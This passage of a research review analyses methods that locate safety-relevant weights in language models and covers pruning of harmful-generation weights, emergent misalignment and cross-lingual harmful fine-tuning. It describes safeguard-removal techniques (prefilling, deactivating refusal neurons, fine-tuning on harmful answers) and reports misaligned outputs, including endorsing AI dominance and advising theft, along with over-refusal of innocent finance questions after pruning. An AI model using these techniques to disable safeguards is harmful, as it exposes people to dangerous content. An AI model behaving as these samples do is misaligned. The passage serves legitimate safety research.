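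Li and colleagues used only one utility dataset, so their figures don't show how consistent each method's results are across datasets that don't concern safety. If ten samples of ordinary instructions also gave SNIP lists with an IoU of about 0.3, the low overlap between safety regions would mostly reflect SNIP's imprecision with 128 examples.

NLSR's 0.01 for Mistral is the lowest figure and probably the hardest to interpret. An adapter affects the model only through the product $BA$, and many different pairs of matrices have the same product. For instance, swapping two rows of $A$ and the matching columns of $B$ moves the weights to new positions but leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. If a separate adapter was trained for each dataset, some of the disagreement could arise because training arranged similar updates differently. Yi and colleagues report that after they exaggerated the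 difference between the adapters, several identification methods picked out very similar safety-critical weights. This agreement is between methods, so different datasets could still lead to different weights.

### What the utility subtraction removes

Li and colleagues next used each method to find a utility region from harmless Alpaca instructions, and subtracted it from all ten safety regions. Overlap fell for every method, with one of the largest drops for SafeNeuron, from 0.62 to 0.16 in Llama-2-7B-Chat. They infer that the parts of the model that contribute only to safety converge poorly across datasets.

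The size of the drop in IoU also gives a minimum for the share of the core that was on the utility list. Subtraction removes items from both the core and the rest of the lists, and IoU falls only if the core loses a larger proportion. For the 1% SNIP lists in Llama-2-7B-Chat, subtracting the top 2% of utility weights lowered the IoU from 0.29 to 0.18, a fall of 38%, so at least 38% of the core must have been on the utility list. For SafeNeuron, the minimum is 67% to 74%, depending on the model. Most of the neurons that SafeNeuron finds with every dataset therefore also matter for ordinary instructions, which is unsurprising because its score does not take refusals into account.

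So the low overlap after subtraction is partly a consequence of the procedure, and refusals may still depend on the shared weights it removes.

Some overlap remained after subtracting utility weights, though. For the same SNIP lists, it was 0.20 after subtracting the top 1% of utility weights, 0.18 after the top 2% and 0.17 after the top 9%. If the remaining overlap mostly reflected general ability that the shorter utility lists had missed, the longest list would probably have reduced it much further. However, the shared weights do not necessarily detect harm. The SNIP and Wanda datasets pair each harmful prompt with only the opening judgement of a refusal, so weights that help to produce those few words could explain much of the remaining overlap.

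### Sampling noise and the order of the datasets

Li and colleagues added the datasets one at a time to see whether the overlap settles at a stable value. For SafeNeuron in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, after the utility subtraction, the result depended on the order in which they added the datasets. When they started with the circuit-breaker dataset and finished with a PKU-SafeRLHF sample, the last addition lowered the IoU by only 3.3%, which looks like convergence. When they reversed the order, adding the circuit-breaker dataset last lowered the IoU by 23.7%.

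Li and colleagues compared the average meaning of the datasets using text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent what a text is about). The nine PKU-SafeRLHF samples were almost identical, and the circuit-breaker dataset was slightly different. The overlap between its safety region and that of each sample was at least 0.10 lower than the overlap between any two samples' regions. Li and colleagues conclude that the overlap does not converge and that regions grow more distinct as their datasets differ more in meaning.

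But the difference between sources seems to explain only a small part of the disagreement. The final IoU was 0.19 in either order, so a 23.7% drop at the last step means that the nine PKU-SafeRLHF samples alone had an IoU of about 0.25. These samples came from a single source and had nearly the same meaning, yet their safety regions already overlapped little, and the change of source lowered the IoU by only another 0.06. Much of the disagreement probably depends on which 200 queries were in each sample.

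SafeNeuron is especially sensitive to this because it excludes any neuron that is inactive for even one query. Suppose a neuron is active for 99.9% of harmful queries, independently across queries. It would be on the list from any one 200-query dataset about 82% of the time, but on all ten lists only about 14% of the time. A region of such neurons would therefore have a ten-way IoU of about 0.14. Requiring activity on only 95% of the queries would probably give much more consistent lists.

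SNIP and Wanda average over examples, so one unusual prompt has less effect. Li and colleagues redrew the AdvBench sample five times, and the standard deviation of the ten-way IoU before subtraction was at most 0.006. This is only a partial check because they kept the other nine datasets the same.

### One kind of harm at a time

Li and colleagues then built datasets that each covered a single kind of harm. They used five for SNIP and Wanda, covering cybercrime, drugs, national security, human trafficking and violence. For SafeNeuron they used twelve, including copyright, privacy and white-collar crime. They tested whether pairs of datasets with more similar meanings gave regions that overlapped more. The correlation was between 0.51 and 0.77 for SNIP and Wanda, and between 0.12 and 0.28 for SafeNeuron.

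The evidence is stronger for Wanda than for SNIP. Wanda's correlations were all 0.74 or higher, with p-values of about 0.01. SNIP's were about 0.68 in Llama-2-13B-Chat, with p-values of 0.03, but only 0.51 to 0.55 in the 7B model, with p-values of 0.10 to 0.13, so chance could plausibly explain the 7B results. The five datasets give only ten pairs, and these are not independent because each dataset appears in four of them, so all these p-values are somewhat too low.

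Across the 66 pairs of SafeNeuron's twelve datasets, the correlation in Llama-3-8B-Instruct is 0.28 (p = 0.02), which accounts for only about 8% of the variation in overlap. Li and colleagues suggest that SafeNeuron may depend more on patterns inside the model than on the meaning of the queries. Sampling noise could also explain the weak correlation, even if meaning mattered a lot.

The link between topic and overlap may also have little to do with safety. A model needs certain weights to process text about drugs, and these weights would score high on a drugs dataset whether or not the requests were harmful. Subtracting a general utility list removes them only if they also rank high for general instructions. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the correlation for 1% SNIP lists was 0.53 before subtraction and 0.52 after, so subtraction barely changed the topic effect. A better control would use harmless questions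 on the same topic, such as how to store a prescription medicine.

A similar problem appears in models that read images. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) reports that the few safety neurons found with harmful images appear tied to surface features of those images.

### The layer method that did not reproduce

The 2025 paper *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* proposes that a small set of consecutive middle layers is crucial for telling malicious requests from normal ones. Its method, SafeLayer, finds these layers in two stages.

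The first stage compares the model's internal vectors for pairs of questions, layer by layer. Some pairs contain two ordinary questions, and others contain one ordinary and one harmful question. In the early layers, the two vectors in a pair are about equally similar for both kinds of pair. A gap in similarity opens in the middle layers and then levels off. The layers where the gap widens are the initial estimate.

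The second stage finds the exact boundary by measuring over-refusal, which is when a model refuses a harmless question that sounds dangerous, such as "How to kill a Python process?". The experimenter multiplies the weights in a group of consecutive layers by a constant, counts the refusals on 731 such questions, then adds one layer to the group and repeats. When the constant is above 1, refusals should rise while the added layers belong to the safety region and fall afterwards, so the peak marks the boundary.

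Li and colleagues tried both stages on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2B and Phi-3-mini. In the first stage, nine new sets of harmful questions produced the same three phases at closely corresponding layers.

Li and colleagues could not reproduce the second stage. The original code for counting refusals was unavailable, so they tried both a list of refusal phrases and GPT-4 as a judge. Neither method reproduced the published number of refusals for the unmodified Llama-2 model, and in Phi-3 the boundary seemed to fall at the last layer. Poor judging by GPT-4 is unlikely to be the reason, because its labels agreed closely with one researcher's on samples of 100 questions per model, with a kappa between 0.88 and 0.98 (1 is perfect agreement).

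Li and colleagues then repeated the search with two other sets of over-refusal questions, and the boundary moved. The curves for Llama-2 peaked at layers 16, 20, 24 and 29, and those for Llama-3 at layers 13, 16 and 28. For Gemma, even the original questions gave a curve too smooth to show a boundary.

A model therefore seems to begin representing harmful and ordinary questions differently at about the same depth across datasets, though the exact edge of the region seems to vary. The difference may not be specific to safety, because a gap could also open if the middle layers simply separated questions by topic.

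### Whether different regions do the same work

Li and colleagues measured which items the regions share. They did not remove the regions found with different datasets and compare the effects, and they leave the relationship between overlap and actual safety to future work. They present their findings as a diagnosis of how consistent the methods are, and do not deny that the methods work in particular settings.

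Other experiments suggest that a region found with one dataset can affect how a model responds to quite different prompts. Zhao and colleagues used the circuit-breaker data to find their safety neurons, about 0.5% of all neurons, and then deactivated them. On three other collections of harmful requests, average attack success rose from 4.2% to 87.2% in Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 19.0% to 82.8% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Deactivating the same number of random neurons raised it only to 6.0% and 21.9%. Average accuracy on tests of knowledge and mathematics fell by 1.7 points in Llama-2 and 3.0 in Llama-3. But Zhao and colleagues used only one dataset to find the neurons, so their result doesn't show that a region found with another dataset would have the same effect.

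High overlap also does not reliably show that a method has found the weights that matter most. In the noise test by Qi, Wu and colleagues, the attack success rate for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on WildJailbreak, a collection that includes disguised harmful requests, was 30.5% before any weights were disturbed. Disturbing the top 1% of weights raised it to 50.5% with SNIP's ranking, 48.0% with Wanda's and 38.8% with SafeNeuron's, compared with 31.6% for random weights. Wanda's rankings overlap across datasets far more than SNIP's do, yet disturbing its top weights raised attack success slightly less.

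*NeST* (Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) selects feed-forward neurons whose activity distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts, then trains only those neurons to strengthen refusals. Training on plainly worded harmful requests reduced average attack success on disguised requests from 44.5% to 1.1% across ten text models. The researchers then gave the same neurons a short round of safety training in ten descendants of these models, fine-tuned for fields such as medicine and finance, which lowered average attack success from 53.8% to 0.8%. Training neurons selected before fine-tuning can therefore still add refusals afterward, although the models' original refusals may have depended on other neurons.

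An experiment with Li and colleagues' ten lists could test the link between overlap and function more directly. It would remove only the weights common to all ten lists, separately remove an equal number that appear on just one list, and compare how often the model still refuses. If removing the common weights caused nearly all the loss of refusals, the lists would reflect the same mechanism along with a lot of noise. If the weights unique to one list mattered just as much, and mainly for prompts like those in their own dataset, the case for separate regions would be much stronger.

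## Harm types tested against each other by pruning

Li and colleagues compared lists of weights, but did not test whether removing the weights found with one kind of harm changes how a model handles another. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran that test in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, though on different weights. They looked for the weights a model uses to write a harmful answer once it is no longer refusing, whereas most earlier methods were designed to find the weights behind refusals. Removing the weights they looked for should make a model safer, unlike removing refusal weights, which makes it more dangerous.

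### The signed importance score

The identification dataset consisted of 412 AdvBench requests with harmful answers. An aligned model would refuse such requests, so Orgad and colleagues generated the answers with a copy of each model from which they had removed the refusal weights. They then scored each weight in the original model:

$$I(W_{ij}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\,W_{ij} \cdot \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial W_{ij}}\,\right]$$

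This is SNIP without the absolute value, and the loss $L$ is now low when a harmful answer is likely. A negative score marks a weight that makes harmful answers more likely, and a positive score marks one that makes them less likely. Ordinary SNIP ranks both kinds together, and the effects of removing both would roughly cancel. Orgad and colleagues remove only weights with strongly negative scores. When they instead removed those with strongly positive scores, the models became more harmful, as expected from the formula.

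Averaging scores with their signs also favours weights whose scores have the same sign on most examples. A weight that scores −0.1 on malware answers and +0.1 on hate speech, for example, averages 0 with the sign and 0.1 without it. On a dataset that mixes many kinds of harm, the signed score will tend to pick general weights even if the model also has many specialised ones. A large effect from weights found with mixed data is poor evidence for a shared mechanism, so the tests that use one harm type at a time matter much more.

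In the second step, Orgad and colleagues used the subtraction that Wei and colleagues introduced. They scored the weights again on 412 harmless Alpaca examples and took the top scorers off the harmful list. For these scores they kept the absolute value, because it is risky to remove a weight that has a large effect on ordinary answers in either direction.

### Less harm, at some cost

The pruning removed about 0.0005% of a model's weights, or roughly 40,000 in a model with eight billion. Wei and colleagues had to remove up to 2.4%, a share several thousand times as large, to eliminate most refusals in Llama-2-chat.

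Orgad and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct on five categories of harmful request: malware, physical harm, privacy violation, hate speech and adult content. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 with the StrongREJECT classifier. Scores are high only for answers that comply and contain specific, relevant information, so gibberish scores low.

An aligned model refuses most of these requests, so the test has to get past the refusals. One way is prefilling, in which the experimenter supplies the opening of a compliant answer and the model continues it. Under prefilling, pruning lowered the harmfulness score from 0.55 to 0.04 in Llama and from 0.17 to almost zero in Qwen 14B. Pruning also caused fairly small losses in accuracy on other tasks. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, fell from 68% to 64% in Llama and from 69%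 to 65% in Qwen. Average accuracy on six reasoning and reading tests fell by five points in Llama and four in Qwen.

Prefilling doesn't fully disable refusals, and pruning made the models refuse more, so some of the drop in harmfulness could come from extra refusals rather than lost ability. To check this, Orgad and colleagues first removed the refusal weights and then also used prefilling. Among settings that lowered TriviaQA accuracy by at most five points, the best still cut harmfulness by 82% in Llama, 95% in Qwen 14B and 91% in Qwen 32B.

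Those are the best results from a sweep over many settings. In a separate experiment, pruning the weights chosen for the main test was less effective against the same combined attack. Scores fell from around 0.65 in the unpruned models to 0.35 in Llama, 0.13 in Qwen 14B and 0.46 in Qwen 32B. That is a large reduction in Qwen 14B, about half in Llama, and under a third in Qwen 32B. The results support the claim that pruning a tiny set of weights can disable harmful answers, but how completely it disables them depends a lot on the settings.

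The pruned models often fail in strange ways, such as repeating a single letter or looping through half-formed warnings. On a scale from 0 to 1, the coherence of Qwen 14B's answers to harmful requests fell from 0.96 to 0.75, while the coherence of its trivia answers barely changed. The damage is therefore fairly specific to harmful requests, but part of what pruning removes is the ability to write sensible text about them.

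Standard benchmarks also do not detect a side effect of pruning on related harmless topics. Orgad and colleagues built a set of innocent questions about personal finance, a field in which models learn to refuse some requests, such as those about insider trading. After pruning, Llama refused 70.1% of these questions, up from 2.3%, and the share it answered at length fell from 86.4% to 12.1%. The pruned Qwen models still answered, but the 14B model apologised in 73.0% of its responses and the 32B model in 45.9%. Neither had apologised before pruning.

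### Whether any ability can be cut out like this

Orgad and colleagues tried the same procedure on factual knowledge to test whether harmful generation is unusual in being removable by pruning a few weights. They scored weights on 1,000 TriviaQA questions with the models' own answers. In all three models, pruning enough to reduce factual accuracy also reduced harmful generation, roughly in proportion. The researchers conclude that factual knowledge is not separable in the way harmful generation is.

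This control is useful but rather easy to pass. Nearly every answer needs facts, including harmful answers, so one would expect factual recall to overlap with other abilities. Harmful answers are a much narrower kind of output, so a closer comparison would be an equally narrow but harmless skill, such as writing recipes or legal letters. Orgad and colleagues leave open whether training also compresses other learned behaviours. Until someone tests a skill of that kind, it is hard to say whether the result is particular to harmful generation or would hold for any narrow skill.

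### From one harm type to another

The cross-category experiment tests whether weights found with one kind of harm are needed for another. The main difficulty is that many requests belong to two categories. For example, a request for malware that steals personal data concerns both malware and privacy. Finding weights with that request and then testing them on privacy would produce apparent transfer simply because the request already involves privacy.

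Orgad and colleagues handled this by filtering both the requests used to find the weights and the requests used for testing. To test transfer from malware to privacy, for example, they had a language model label every AdvBench request with all the categories that applied. They kept the requests labelled as malware but not privacy and checked by hand that no privacy requests remained. They then removed any requests that involved malware from the privacy requests in HEx-PHI, the separate test collection. They tested a pair of categories only if at least 50 requests were left for finding the weights, because pruning based on smaller sets often damaged the model's general ability.

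In all three models, pruning the weights found with any single category substantially reduced harmful output in all the others. Pruning the weights found with malware requests, for instance, also reduced hate speech, instructions for physical harm, and adult content. The averaging problem described above doesn't apply here, because each score was calculated from only one category and so could not have favoured weights for serving several.

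The lists of weights also overlap. Within each layer, Orgad and colleagues computed the IoU between the lists for different harm categories, and between each of these and a list found with TriviaQA. The harm lists consistently overlapped more with each other than with the TriviaQA list, and their overlap with that list was close to zero. Chance alone would give lists this short an IoU of only about 0.0000025, so the comparison with TriviaQA is more informative than a comparison with chance.

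These results don't contradict the low ten-way overlap that Li and colleagues found, because they compared weights behind refusals. Pruning can also transfer between harm types whose lists of weights only partly match.

Orgad and colleagues interpret the result as showing that the harm categories share a general ability to produce harmful content. A more modest interpretation is that the shared weights help a model continue with an answer that its training taught it to refuse. This describes all the AdvBench answers, whatever their subject, but not the ordinary answers in Alpaca and TriviaQA. The refusals of innocent financial questions fit the modest interpretation fairly well, and Orgad and colleagues also tie the mechanism closely to content that the model has learned to refuse. The two interpretations lead to different predictions about harmful material that a model never learned to refuse,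 such as subtly bad advice. The emergent misalignment experiments described below come close to testing these predictions.

A rise in refusals across harm types could also be mistaken for a shared mechanism, because refusals look much the same for malware and hate speech. The combined attack makes it unlikely that refusals alone explain the result, at least for the weights found with all of AdvBench.

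### Other weights can do the same work

Pruning shows that a model needs certain weights to behave as it does, but not that those weights are enough. Forty thousand weights scattered through a network could not produce a phishing email without the other eight billion, which the model needs to form sentences, recall facts and understand the request.

Orgad and colleagues also tried protecting the top-ranked harmful weights and pruning the next-ranked ones instead, and harmfulness fell again. In Llama, this reduced general ability more than pruning the top set did. In the Qwen models, the loss of general ability was similar, but much more of the harmful ability survived, especially in the 32B model. The ranking therefore does identify the more important weights, but lower-ranked weights also support harmful answers, and there is no sharp cutoff between the two groups. Li and colleagues suspected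 a similar lack of a precise boundary for refusals.

Fine-tuning can also bring back much of what pruning removes. Orgad and colleagues partly restored harmful answers by training the pruned models on 30 harmful examples. The measured recovery depends on the grader. When asked for a tool that writes fake business reviews, for example, the unpruned model listed the tool's features in detail, while the pruned model gave a name and a one-sentence description. StrongREJECT scored these answers 0.95 and 0.81, although the second would be almost useless.

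A second evaluation scored how useful each answer would be to a malicious user, on a scale from 1 to 10, and showed a bigger difference. After fine-tuning and with prefilling, the unpruned models had a median score of 9, while the pruned models had a larger share of answers scoring 4 or less. Pruning therefore left the underlying knowledge in place but made it harder to turn into a working answer. Orgad and colleagues present pruning as a way to study models and not as a finished defence, which seems right because a little training undoes part of the effect.

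### How separability grows during training

Harmful generation may not be separable from a model's other abilities at the start of training. To test this, Orgad and colleagues pruned OLMo-3-7B checkpoints from successive stages of training, which the model's developers had released. They pruned each checkpoint at many strengths and recorded the largest drop in harmfulness achieved while TriviaQA accuracy fell by no more than five points.

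| OLMo-3-7B checkpoint | Drop under prefilling | Drop with refusal weights also removed |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 37.1% | not tested |
| After mid-training | 46.4% | not tested |
| After long-context training | 70.4% | not tested |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| After DPO | 98.0% | 83.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 72.8% |

Under prefilling, separability rises at every stage, but the last column shows that supervised fine-tuning contributes less than it seems to. At that checkpoint, pruning mostly strengthened refusals, raising the refusal rate under prefilling from 46% to 96%. Most of the benefit disappeared when the refusal weights were removed. After DPO, however, pruning reduced harmful answers even without refusals. Orgad and colleagues infer that alignment happens in two stages, in which a model first learns to refuse and further training then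 concentrates harmful generation in a small set of weights.

The gap between supervised fine-tuning and DPO is sensitive to the allowed loss in accuracy, though. Orgad and colleagues also set the limit at 10% of each checkpoint's starting accuracy, which is slightly stricter at about 4.4 points here. With that limit, the last column would read 29.2%, 36.6% and 29.3%, and the advantage of DPO nearly vanishes. At 20% it reappears, with drops of 40.2%, 94.0% and 95.6%. Pruning can therefore separate harmful generation from general ability after DPO, but with some loss of general ability.

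Evidence from other models is mixed on whether safety training causes the separation. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had instruction tuning but no explicit safety training, looks fairly separable under prefilling (a 65.5% drop with at most five points of accuracy lost). With its refusal weights removed, the drop is only 12.2%, which fits the hypothesis. But the Qwen2.5 base models were highly separable before any instruction tuning, with drops above 93% under prefilling. They also refused 40% to 48% of harmful requests under that attack. Orgad and colleagues suggest, plausibly but after the fact, that the models' pretraining data already included examples of aligned behaviour.

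The OLMo series also can't isolate the effect of safety training, since each stage changes many other things about the model. Applying DPO to the same checkpoint with only helpfulness preference data would show whether the safety examples matter or whether any preference training has this effect.

Whether pruning can separate harmful generation from utility also seems to depend on model size. Among Qwen2.5-Instruct models, pruning could not separate the two at 1.5 billion parameters. It could at 7 billion, but with a significant loss of utility, and separation was best at 14 and 32 billion.

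### Generating, refusing, explaining and detecting harm

Orgad and colleagues searched separately for the weights behind a model's ability to write a harmful answer, refuse to write one, explain why a request is harmful, and answer yes or no when asked whether it is. The four resulting sets of weights, all of which could be called safety-relevant, overlapped little. The intersection over union (IoU) between any two was below 0.033, which for sets of equal size means that they share at most about 6% of their weights.

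The table gives results for two models before and after pruning, to show whether the abilities are also independent in practice. The ranges reflect the two methods Orgad and colleagues used to remove refusal weights. A grader scored the explanations from 1 to 5.

| Model | Weights removed | Refusals of harmful requests | Explanation score | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
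| Llama 8B | None | 85% | 4.6 | 99% | 2% |
| Llama 8B | Generation | 99% | 4.2 | 100% | 32% |
| Llama 8B | Refusal | 6–11% | 3.0–3.8 | 99% | 39–63% |
| Qwen 14B | None | 100% | 5.0 | 99% | 0% |
| Qwen 14B | Generation | 100% | 3.9 | 90% | 8% |
| Qwen 14B | Refusal | 4–19% | 2.4–3.7 | 18–63% | 0–12% |

The clearest result is that removing the generation weights nearly ended harmful answers but left refusals in place, while removing the refusal weights did the reverse. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. When one injury impairs speech but spares comprehension and another does the opposite, they infer that the two abilities rely on at least partly different mechanisms.

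The case for explanation and detection is weaker. Pruning the generation weights raised the share of harmless requests that Llama flagged as harmful from 2% to 32%. Both models also refused almost every request to explain why something is harmful, although Qwen had refused only 1% of these before pruning. Orgad and colleagues had to use prefilling to get the explanation scores in the table. They interpret this as an overactive refusal mechanism blocking abilities that are still largely intact. The explanation scores support this interpretation, but the pruned model would be a poor content moderator in ordinary use.

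Removing refusal weights did even more damage to the other abilities. In Qwen, the more aggressive pruning method produced fluent explanations that missed the point. One was that a request about pirating software was harmful because the phrase "pirate software" is ambiguous. Removing one set of weights can therefore affect abilities that depend on another set, even when the two sets barely overlap.

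The search for detection weights did not clearly isolate the ability to recognise harm in either model. In Llama, no setting removed detection without also wrecking trivia answers and coherence. In Qwen, the pruned model flagged none of the harmful requests, but it answered "no" to nearly every request, harmful or harmless. Its average on the six reasoning and reading tests also dropped from 66% to 51%, and at least one of those tests consists of yes-or-no questions. The pruning may have removed the habit of answering "yes" at least as much as the ability to recognise harm.

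The overlap between the two sets of refusal weights is similarly hard to interpret. The method from Wei and colleagues removes about 2,600 times as many weights as the signed method, and Orgad and colleagues report an overlap of 0.02% between the two sets in Llama. If that figure is an intersection over union (IoU), the highest possible value for sets of such unequal size is about 0.04%, so roughly half the smaller set would lie inside the larger one. If it is the share of the smaller set that lies inside the larger one, the two are almost completely separate, even though removing either one stops most refusals.

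Orgad and colleagues also tested whether each mechanism is confined to one part of the network. They took the weights found across the whole model and pruned only those within a run of consecutive layers. For refusals, pruning five to seven layers was enough to match the full effect. In Llama, which has 32 layers, layers 11 to 15 (counting from zero) were enough. For harmful generation, the shortest run that worked in Llama covered half the model, and in the Qwen models no run of half the layers or fewer was enough.

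They conclude that refusals pass through a narrow gate while harmful generation is spread widely. The comparison isn't quite even, because they used the larger of the two refusal sets. If that set's weights are spread evenly across layers, five layers of it contain hundreds of times as many weights as the whole generation set, so part of the difference could come from how many weights they removed. Still, the result rules out the simplest account of harmful generation, in which pruning cuts one localised step that every harmful answer passes through.

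### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning a model on bad examples from one narrow domain. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known example, in which a model trained only on insecure code endorsed AI dominance and extremist politics. Later experiments produced the same effect with bad medical, financial and risk-taking advice.

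Orgad and colleagues propose that bad behaviour spreads because a few shared weights support many kinds of harmful output. Training a model to give bad medical advice would change those weights, and so affect the other kinds of harmful output they support. If so, removing the relevant weights before that training should keep the bad behaviour from spreading.

The test used three datasets of 6,000 examples each: bad medical advice, dangerous advice about extreme sports, and risky financial advice.

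1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on 5,000 of the examples.
2. Have the copy answer the remaining 1,000 prompts, and use those answers to score the weights.
3. Prune the highest-ranked weights from the original model, which has had no bad training.
4. Fine-tune the pruned model on bad advice and see how it answers unrelated questions.

The unrelated questions were eight open-ended prompts, such as what to do about boredom, and GPT-4o graded the answers. An answer counted as emergent misalignment only if it was misaligned, coherent and outside the domain of the training data. The last condition matters because one question was how to make a quick buck, which a model trained on risky financial advice would answer badly without having generalised.

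In one example, a user writes that they have had enough of their husband and asks what to do. After training on bad medical advice, Qwen 14B suggested stealing from him to gain leverage. The pruned version, given the same training, suggested couples therapy.

Pruning weights found with the same domain as the training data substantially reduced emergent misalignment. In most conditions, pruning weights found with a different domain worked about as well. For example, pruning weights found with extreme sports also limited emergent misalignment from training on bad medical advice. Pruning random weights of similar size had no such effect. The weight sets for the three domains overlapped more with each other than with the TriviaQA set.

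Orgad and colleagues tested the models on the same prompts they had used to find the weights, and pruned and unpruned models gave equally bad advice. This ruled out the possibility that pruned models seemed safer only because they had failed to learn the bad advice. Pruning limited how far the behavior spread without preventing the models from learning it. The side effects were usually small, although pruning with the extreme sports prompts noticeably lowered Qwen 14B's scores on coding tests.

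When Orgad and colleagues instead removed the weights behind ordinary harmful answers, found with AdvBench, and then trained the models on bad advice, emergent misalignment fell only in some cases, and by much less. This counts against a single mechanism for harm. Malware and hate speech seem to share some weights, and bad medical and financial advice seem to share some, but the two sets are largely different. The finding also supports the modest reading of the cross-category result, because models do not learn to refuse to give bad advice in answer to innocent questions in the way they learn to refuse requests for malware.

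The unity among the three bad-advice domains may also be narrower than it looks, because they differ in subject but all consist of advice. Askin and colleagues separated the two factors by crossing three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They trained a model on bad answers from one combination and tested it on all twelve. Misalignment spread more strongly to prompts that shared the task than to prompts that shared the subject. Misalignment from bad medical advice should therefore spread easily to financial advice, and the same weights might well be involved in both. A harder test for pruning would be to use bad advice to identify the weights, then see whether removing them limits the spread of misalignment from training on bad critiques or summaries.

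The effect also may not depend on weights specific to harm. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe Orgad and colleagues as arguing that fine-tuning "releases" harmful capabilities that had been compressed. Zhang and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning shifts a model's activations for unrelated prompts in directions similar to those for the training prompts. They think a model may generalise bad behaviour to new prompts partly because it already represents those prompts similarly to the training prompts, which would also be true of good behaviour.

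Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on real chemistry answers from a question-and-answer site. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and the most upvoted ones did too, to a lesser degree. Training on good chemistry answers should do little to strengthen the weights a model uses for harmful output, so some of what researchers measure as emergent misalignment may be the gradual loss of earlier safety training. Qi, Zeng and colleagues had already seen this loss after fine-tuning on harmless data.

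## Safety parameters across languages and between text and images

Most of the safety regions described so far were found using English prompts. Two papers reach opposite conclusions about whether different languages share safety parameters. In *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, Zhao and colleagues conclude that each language has its own safety neurons, with minimal overlap. In *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*, Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024) conclude that all the languages they compared share a large set of safety weights. If languages do share these weights, a developer could look for the ones behind refusals in Bengali using English data, which is much easier to get, rather than searching separately for each language.

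### Harmful fine-tuning in one language affects all nine

Poppi and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 harmful requests with compliant answers, using one language at a time. They then tested the models in English, Italian, French, Chinese, Hindi, Bengali, Russian, Arabic and Tagalog. They counted an answer as a violation only if two automatic judges both rated it harmful.

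Violations rose in all nine languages, whichever language was used for fine-tuning. After fine-tuning in English, for example, Qwen-2's violation rate rose from 0% to 51% in English, from 0% to 49% in Chinese and from 9% to 40% in Bengali. The models kept most of their general knowledge, although Qwen-2's accuracy on a Bengali knowledge test fell from 50.5% to 42.0%.

One explanation is that refusals in all these languages depend on some of the same weights. To look for them, Poppi and colleagues multiply the change that fine-tuning made to each weight by the gradient of the loss on harmful answers:

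$$I(\theta_i) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,\left|\,(\theta_i^{\mathrm{ft}} - \theta_i^{\mathrm{pre}}) \cdot \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \theta_i^{\mathrm{pre}}}\,\right|$$

Here $\theta_i^{\mathrm{pre}}$ is the weight in the aligned model and $\theta_i^{\mathrm{ft}}$ is the same weight after harmful fine-tuning. If fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.52 and the gradient is −3, the loss on the harmful answer should fall by about 0.06, which gives a score of 0.06. A weight ranks high only if fine-tuning changed it and the loss on harmful answers is sensitive to it. SNIP uses the same formula with zero in place of the fine-tuned value, so it estimates the effect of removing the weight rather than the effect of the change made during fine-tuning.

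Poppi and colleagues put the top 20% of weights on the list. Copying only those weights from the fine-tuned model into the aligned one produced about as many violations as the full fine-tuning, so the list contains most of the weights needed to produce that effect.

They made a list for each language by computing the gradient on harmful examples in that language, using the same fine-tuned model each time. The table gives the share of weights that two lists have in common. Each row compares the list for the fine-tuning language with the lists for four other languages and with a benign list made from ordinary instructions.

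| Model | Fine-tuning language | Overlap with other languages' lists | Overlap with benign list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 | English | Italian 90.5%, Chinese 71.4%, Bengali 67.7%, Arabic 61.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen-2 | Italian | English 83.4%, Chinese 83.3%, Bengali 58.0%, Arabic 54.3% | 36.1% |
| Qwen-2 | Chinese | Italian 84.6%, English 69.7%, Bengali 50.4%, Arabic 50.4% | 36.9% |
| Llama-3.1 | English | French, Hindi, Russian and Tagalog, each 98.9% | 49.5% |
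| Llama-3.1 | French | Tagalog 69.3%, Russian 68.9%, English 67.4%, Hindi 67.2% | 52.7% |
| Llama-3.1 | Hindi | Tagalog 71.2%, English 69.9%, French 68.0%, Russian 66.7% | 50.8% |

### How much of the overlap comes from the method

Chance alone would give an overlap of 20%, but that baseline is too low here. All the lists in a row come from the same fine-tuned model, so they use the same weight change. A weight that changed a lot tends to score high with examples in any language, and a weight that did not change scores zero with all of them. The lists for two languages would therefore tend to overlap by more than 20% even if their gradients were unrelated.

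The benign list is a fairer comparison than chance because it also uses the same weight change. In Qwen-2, English and Bengali share 67.7%, 48 points above chance but only 32 above the benign list. In the French and Hindi rows for Llama-3.1, the overlap between languages is only about 15 to 20 points above the benign list.

The Llama-3.1 results also show how much the weight change affects the overlap. The gradients come from the aligned model, before any fine-tuning, so the English and French gradients should be the same whichever fine-tuned model one uses. Yet the English and French lists share 98.9% of their weights when computed with the English weight change and 67.4% when computed with the French one. That difference of more than 30 points must come from the fine-tuning run. Poppi and colleagues suggest that Llama's internal concepts lie closer to English than to other languages, which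 may be part of the reason. In Qwen-2, the choice of weight change makes much less difference (90.5% and 83.4% for English and Italian, 71.4% and 69.7% for English and Chinese).

The benign list may be too weak a baseline. The harmful examples in different languages are translations from one English collection, whereas the benign examples cover different subjects, so the harmful lists could overlap because their examples have the same content. A useful control would compare the lists from English and Italian versions of the same harmless text. If those also shared 90%, the overlap between the harmful lists would be little evidence of parameters specific to safety.

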